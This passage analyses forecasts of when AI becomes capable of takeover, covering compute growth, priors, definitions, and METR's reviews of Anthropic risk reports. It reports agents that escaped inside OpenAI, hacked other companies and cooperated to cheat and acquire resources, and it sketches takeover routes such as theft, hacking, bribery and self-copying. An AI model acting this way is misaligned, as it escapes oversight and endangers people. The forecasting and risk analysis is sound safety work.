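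Raising the lower anchor has a larger effect on the forecast for the next four years. About 13.8 orders of magnitude remain between the new anchor and 10^43. Four more years at the same rate would cover 4.1 of them, which gives a 30% chance of reaching T in that time. A forecaster who still assumed 3.6-fold growth would give 13% for the same period.

But the new anchor is only as reliable as the estimate of algorithmic progress behind it. Epoch AI's 80% interval for yearly software gains is twofold to fiftyfold. If those rates had held for six years, the lower anchor would now be anywhere from 10^28 to beyond 10^36 FLOP. At the upper end, developers would already have passed the median of Cotra's middle anchor, and the log-uniform prior would have given them a 68% chance of reaching T by now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60×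 per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That estimate measures how little compute a newer model needs to match an older one, which may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

The growth rate of effective compute may also have changed again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 models for which OpenAI published a measure of how well they predict OpenAI's own code. The measure improved by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has improved by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Nobody has converted this into growth in effective compute, but a forecast that extends the 10.7-fold rate could repeat Cotra's mistake.

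Intermediate thresholds offer a better partial test, because a forecaster can measure one and then predict the distance to the next. Davidson's best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* is that AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. Once an AI can do 20%, the remaining distance doesn't depend on how much algorithms have improved since 2020. Covering it would take about four years if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, and about seven if it grew 3.6-fold. Researchers could check the model earlier by comparing its predictions with smaller steps, such as from 5% of tasks to 10%.

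Forecasters can also update on direct observation, without counting FLOP. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards shorter timelines after a METR report on AI research inside companies, because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster.

### Would wider forecasts have done better?

Forecasts that didn't use biological anchors were mostly too slow as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score had reached 94% by September 2026.

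The superforecasters' poor result shows that a good record in one field guarantees little in another. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, they had done about as well as subject experts overall on 38 questions about several kinds of risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often placed his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in percentage points when he should have used ratios. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Both errors made his forecasts too low, rather than his intervals too narrow. Across his five formal forecasts, three outcomes fell inside his intervals and two fell far above them. If these had been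 80% intervals on unrelated questions, two or more would miss by chance about a quarter of the time.

Wider intervals would still have helped with large surprises. A forecaster in 2020 who expected 3.6-fold growth might have described effective compute in 2026 with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The measured value was 2.8 orders of magnitude above the centre. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the curve gives the actual value a density of 0.7% per order of magnitude. A standard deviation of three raises this to 8.5%, but a standard deviation of ten lowers it to 3.8%. Better research on the growth rate would have helped more than extra width, since moving the centre of the original narrow curve to within one order of magnitude of the truth would have given 24%.

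Mathematics produced the largest miss. Todd reports that the median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. A forecaster who kept the 30-year median and assumed a constant yearly chance would have put the probability of a solution within 21 months at 4%. A log-uniform prior over waiting times from one year to 900 years has the same median and gives 8%. Widening the range to between a tenth of a year and 9,000 years keeps the median at 30 years but raises the probability to 25%. Both log-uniform priors do better than the constant-chance forecast, but how much better depends on endpoints that nobody had a good way to choose.

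An equally wide distribution would have done worse on questions about the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Spreading probability over several orders of magnitude of economic impact would have given a substantial chance to upheavals that did not happen.

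## Three methods applied to the capability needed for takeover

Takeover capability is harder to judge than mathematical ability. Forecasters can agree on how to score a mathematics test, but even when they agree about what an AI system can do, they may disagree about whether it could take power from humanity.

### What makes a system capable of takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has used the term "takeover-capable AI" to mean roughly a system with a better than 25% chance of taking over if it tried and no other actor had powerful AI. Such a system could escape and build a stronger AI that it controls, help its developers seize power, or work with an adversary of the United States.

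A commenter objected that this definition depends more on what AI other actors have than on the system itself. Suppose a leading AI company, or China, could be sure that nobody else would have powerful AI. Once it had developed better systems, it would have a huge advantage, and a forecaster could plausibly give it more than a 25% chance of taking over. Today's models might then already count as takeover-capable, although they would have contributed little to the takeover.

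The commenter proposed looking at the difference an intervention makes. For example, compare a world where companies secure their models immediately with one where thieves take the current models first and companies secure all later ones. If the risk of an AI-assisted takeover is at least twice as high in the world with the theft, the current models would count as dangerous to lose. Greenblatt agreed that his own definition made the situation hard to reason about, but found this approach even harder.

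Greenblatt later offered a definition he preferred, in which a system is takeover-capable once plausible interventions on human institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. The commenter asked what could stop China if no other country could build powerful AI, since China could develop its own supply chains and put data centres underground. Greenblatt replied that he would count a delay as success.

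Under all of these definitions, T depends on the rest of the world as well as on the AI system. Better computer security and trustworthy AI systems that watch for untrustworthy ones raise T, while connecting AI to weapons, factories and company networks lowers it. A model can therefore cross the threshold without further training if people deploy it more widely, and a stronger model can be further from the threshold than its predecessor if defences have improved faster than AI. An estimate of T in effective compute has to state the defences and deployment it assumes, as well as the date of the algorithms.

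It also has to specify whose takeover counts. The commenter suggested counting only cases where the AI itself ends up holding power, even if people help it. This would clearly exclude current systems, but it would also exclude a dictator who uses AI to seize a country and stays in charge.

### Are today's models below the threshold?

The usual lower anchor is that present models have not taken over. This shows that they can't only if they would have tried. Let p be the chance, before looking at the record, that present models are capable enough, and let q be the chance that a capable model would by now have made an attempt that people noticed. If nobody has noticed an attempt, the chance that the models are capable is

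p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

If p is 10% and q is 50%, this gives 5.3%. If q is only 10%, it gives 9.1%, so the quiet record hardly changes the estimate. q is low if a capable model might not try, either because it has no wish for power or because it expects a better chance later.

Events in 2026 give some evidence about q. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents cooperated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources. So some systems act against their developers' wishes when they have the opportunity. But cheating on a task is a much smaller aim than ruling the world, and a model that cheats may never attempt a takeover. The incidents are better evidence about capability, because the agents got further than their developers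 intended and still did not keep control of anything important.

Evaluators have also relied on the lack of serious incidents. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't misbehave often, but weak evidence that it wouldn't misbehave if it had a good opportunity, because a few weeks of answering customers may not have provided one.

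Capability tests avoid the question of motive, but they must be hard enough to show a model's limits. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in a quick evaluation before the model's release, and could not establish an upper bound on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on weaknesses it had seen, such as misread instructions and poor choices about what to measure, and partly on the trend across earlier models. The lower anchor is therefore also a judgement, though it is fairly well supported.

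A system's weaknesses may matter more than its peak ability. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that poor reliability, not lack of capability, protects people from a takeover for now. A simple calculation supports this. If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the plan 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Reaching Greenblatt's 25% would require about 98.6% per step. Real plans are easier because some errors can be repaired, but the example shows how a modest gain in reliability could turn a system with almost no chance of success into a dangerous one.

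### Is any system certainly above it?

People usually imagine the upper anchor as a system far beyond every human organisation. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A system with much greater military capacity than humanity could win a war against humanity, but this is true by definition, and nobody knows how much effective compute such a system would need. A forecaster can instead choose a definite amount, such as a billion times today's effective compute, but that amount might not be enough. The upper anchor on T is therefore rough.

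Some people doubt that even a very intelligent system could take over quickly. One participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that AI depends on electricity, chips and long supply chains that people maintain. A takeover violent enough to remove humanity from power would also break these industries, and the participant expected the power grid to fail within days. New technology might eventually replace the supply chains, but developing it would take a year or more of real-world experiments, and the AI would need people until then.

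Another participant thought an AI would not need exotic technology to take over. It could quickly earn or steal a lot of money, break into most of the world's computers, and hire, bribe, trick or threaten people into doing what it wanted. It could also survive the collapse of industry by operating on a small scale. A single system as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, with a solar panel and two robots, could scavenge more chips and panels and copy itself, and it would have all the time it needed. The participant argued that since Stalin gained control of Russia without superhuman intelligence, an AI could do something similar. The doubter replied that Stalin waited for years and already held a powerful office, but did not deny that an AI could take over in the long run.

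In a related argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computational physicist says that an AI designing a new weapon or factory would have to experiment, because exact simulations of even small groups of atoms quickly need more memory than any computer could have. Experiments take time, fail and attract attention. A weaker AI might also attack too early because it expects a stronger rival to replace it, and a failed attack would lead governments to impose stricter controls. T would then rise with each failure, and if it rose faster than AI improved, no system would ever reach it.

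The objections about logistics and experiments are good reasons to doubt that a newly superintelligent AI could take over within weeks. They are much weaker against an AI that already does most of the world's work, because people would have given it the supply chains and laboratories. Cotra has described a point at which the whole industry that makes and runs AI, from chip factories to power plants, would produce more with no people working in it. She thinks AI systems could then easily take over if they tried. This point is a better upper anchor than raw intelligence because it includes the logistics. It may also come much later, since robots have to be built.

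### One example, three methods

Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year, close to the 10.7-fold growth measured for recent years, and that the forecaster's upper anchor is nine orders of magnitude above today's level, a figure invented for this example. If today's models are below T, the log-uniform prior gives each of the nine orders a ninth of the probability, so the chance that AI crosses the threshold within two years is 2/9, or 22%. An upper anchor six orders above today's level gives 33%, and one twelve orders above gives 17%.

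A forecaster who can't choose among these anchors can use a credal set that contains all three priors. The chance of crossing within two years is then 17% to 33%. A forecaster who accepts only the bounds, with no view about what lies between them, has to give a range of 0% to 100%.

| Method | Crossing within two years | Crossing within five years | Crossing in years four and five, if still below after three |
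|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, upper anchor at 6 orders | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Log-uniform, upper anchor at 9 orders | 22% | 56% | 33% |
| Log-uniform, upper anchor at 12 orders | 17% | 42% | 22% |
| Credal set of the three priors | 17% to 33% | 42% to 83% | 22% to 67% |
| Bounds alone | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The last column applies only if somebody can tell after three years that AI is still below the threshold, which may not be possible for takeover. Without good tests, the forecaster cannot raise the lower anchor and has to accept a growing chance that AI has already crossed T. With the middle prior, that chance is 33% after three years.

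The estimate can allow for the possibility that T lies outside either anchor. If there is a 5% chance that today's models are already above T, the chance of being above it within two years rises from 22% to 26%. Reserving a 20% probability for thresholds beyond the upper anchor instead lowers the 22% to 18%. Moving the upper anchor by three orders of magnitude has a larger effect than either adjustment.

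A moving threshold matters about as much. If defences improve enough to raise T by half an order of magnitude a year, AI gains on it by only half an order a year, and the 22% falls to 11%. If people connect AI to so many important systems that T falls by half an order a year, the chance rises to 33%, the same as with the lowest upper anchor. Forecasters should estimate how fast T moves separately, because governments can influence it, unlike the amount of computation evolution used.

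The calculation also treats each order of magnitude alike, though a small increase in the right place might make a large difference. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to a nuclear reaction. Adding a little uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet people went to the moon. Making a model three or four times as large, and increasing its training data in proportion, would take 9 to 16 times as much training computation. This is about one order of magnitude, or one year in the example.

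The comparison shows that the range just above today's level should get some probability, but not how much. According to the page, nobody knows where such thresholds are or how close AI is to them. The middle prior already allows for a threshold in that range, since it puts 11% on the next order of magnitude.

### What experts could add

The organisers of an elicitation would first specify the conditions that the definitions leave open. They might describe a system that runs on one company's computers, with security at its December 2026 level and rival systems a few months behind. They would then ask participants how many orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond today's best model such a system would need for a 25% chance of taking over. Participants would give their limits, quartiles and reasons privately before any discussion.

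Few people could answer this well because it covers too many subjects, so it would be better to ask different experts about different parts. Security specialists could estimate how long an AI could operate on a company's computers before staff noticed. Grid engineers could say how long power would last without willing operators, and what robots would need to do to replace them. Military planners know how armies run out of supplies. These experts could tell a forecaster something about the upper anchor that AI researchers may not know.

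Suppose the engineers persuade the panel that no AI could run its own power supply and chip factories until effective compute is seven orders of magnitude above today's. The panel puts half its probability on takeovers that require this independence, and in those cases T is at least seven orders away. It puts the other half on takeovers in which the AI gets people to keep everything running, and for those it uses the middle log-uniform prior. Together, the fact about industry and the panel's judgement about whether the AI would need people lower the chance of crossing T within two years from 22% to 11%.

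The organisers could test the experts on the early steps, for example by hiding an unauthorised agent in a company's network and asking them how soon staff will find it. Later steps, such as defeating several governments at once, would remain untested.

Companies have used much simpler methods for thresholds that are easier to observe. In February 2026, Anthropic based its judgement that its model could not yet automate research mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Staff who use a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses, but they also have a stake in the company's products, and with 16 answers, one changed answer moves the result by six percentage points. A structured elicitation would have added outside experts and seed questions.

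### Ord's broad distribution

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should have broad timelines for AI, rather than short or long ones. His forecast is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with ours. He gives a median of 2038, with an 80% chance that such AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

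Ord's main reason for such a wide distribution is that well-informed people disagree. To be confident in a narrow range, a forecaster has to believe that equally capable colleagues with other views are almost certainly wrong. Ord adds that many of these colleagues have wide distributions themselves. For example, Kokotajlo has a reputation for expecting AI very soon, and his median for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. Ord thinks mixing the distributions of several such experts is a reasonable approach.

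Unlike a credal set, an equal mixture gives a single probability, but it assumes the experts deserve equal trust. Disagreement among experts is also an imperfect guide to how uncertain we should be. Experts who have read the same few reports may agree too closely, and a panel may disagree widely because half its members have not followed the subject.

Ord's distribution differs greatly from the log-uniform prior over compute. If compute grows at a constant rate, that prior spreads probability evenly over calendar years, so with an upper anchor nine orders of magnitude away, the crossing is certain within nine years. Ord gives it less than a 50% chance by then. His figures are closer to a log-uniform distribution over waiting time. If 10% of the probability lies below 3 years, 10% lies above 100 years and the rest is log-uniform between them, the chance of crossing within five years is 22%,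 and Ord gives about one in five. The median of this distribution is 2043, somewhat later than his.

The long tail is sensible because growth in effective compute may slow and the upper anchor may be wrong. It also reflects Ord's stricter definition of the event, which requires faster scientific progress as well as the ability to take over.

Commenters replying to Ord questioned whether the transformative change he described is a single event. He had given three examples: AI that could take over if misaligned, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. One commenter thought that the ability to take over might come years after the other two and that each needs its own distribution. Another expected people to argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over.

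Ord accepted that his examples were vague, but saw no precise replacement that would serve his purpose. A forecaster could predict when AI will be able to replace 99% of remote jobs, but would then have to estimate how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. The last 1% of jobs might also remain for reasons unrelated to danger, such as legal responsibility. Ord is right that a precise question isn't always the useful one, but a vaguely defined event makes it harder to learn from disagreement.

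Another commenter agreed distributions should be wide but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and said accounting for other experts' views made little difference. Work done now may have more influence if AI comes early, since fewer people are preparing for that case, and most of it will still be useful if AI comes late.

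### Which decisions depend on the method

A precaution that works for two years is worth taking under all three log-uniform priors if it costs 10% of the loss it would prevent, and under none of them if it costs 40%. The choice of upper anchor matters only if the cost is between 17% and 33% of that loss. Ord's distribution gives a chance of less than 10% that the threshold is reached within two years, so someone who uses that distribution would reject some precautions that are worthwhile under the log-uniform priors. Cheap measures, such as better protection against the theft of models, may be worthwhile under all four distributions.

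The disagreement is larger for long projects. Suppose a research programme takes five years and is useless if AI crosses the threshold first, but is otherwise worth twice as much as anything the same people could do immediately. They should choose it if the chance that AI will not have crossed the threshold by then is more than 50%.

| Distribution | Chance that the threshold is still ahead after five years | Choose the long project? |
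|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, upper anchor at 6 orders | 17% | No |
| Log-uniform, upper anchor at 9 orders | 44% | No |
| Log-uniform, upper anchor at 12 orders | 58% | Yes |
| Ord's distribution | about 80% | Yes |

Reserving 20% for thresholds above the nine-order anchor raises the 44% to 56% and reverses that decision. Ord makes a similar argument about writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. A one-in-five chance that it comes too late still leaves 80% of its expected value. His conclusion is sound given his distribution, but a forecaster who expects rapid growth to continue could reasonably reach the opposite one.

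A large community can divide its efforts, with some people preparing for the threshold to be crossed early while others start projects that need a decade. The exact probability then affects how many people do each, which is a less drastic decision than whether to do one at all. Governments have less freedom when a measure, such as a pause in training, applies to everyone.

### A safety judgement that rests on the threshold

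The threshold already matters in assessments of real models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, hidden and severe misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and that relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

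In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk from the models of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

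This verdict depends on the view that the July models were well below T. A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the risk could rise. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being capable of takeover, a capable model has a 30% chance of trying, and safeguards then have a 50% chance of failing. The risk is 0.3%. Under the middle log-uniform prior, two years of growth raise the first figure to about 24%. If nothing else improves, the risk becomes 3.6%, twelve times as high. If alignment training had instead provided most of the safety, a rise in capability would matter much less.

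METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), drew on much more private information and gives a reason to doubt the assumption of steady growth. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If automation raised growth in effective compute to three orders of magnitude a year, the chance of crossing T within two years would rise from 22% to 67% under the middle prior, and would range from 50% to 100% under the credal set.

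Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the same point without using a prior. She argues that nobody can confidently bound the risk even over a few months, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce systems able to overpower humanity. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether models would try, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only a verdict. Outside researchers could then check METR's reasons for thinking a model is below the threshold, and update their own estimates when one of those reasons no longer holds.
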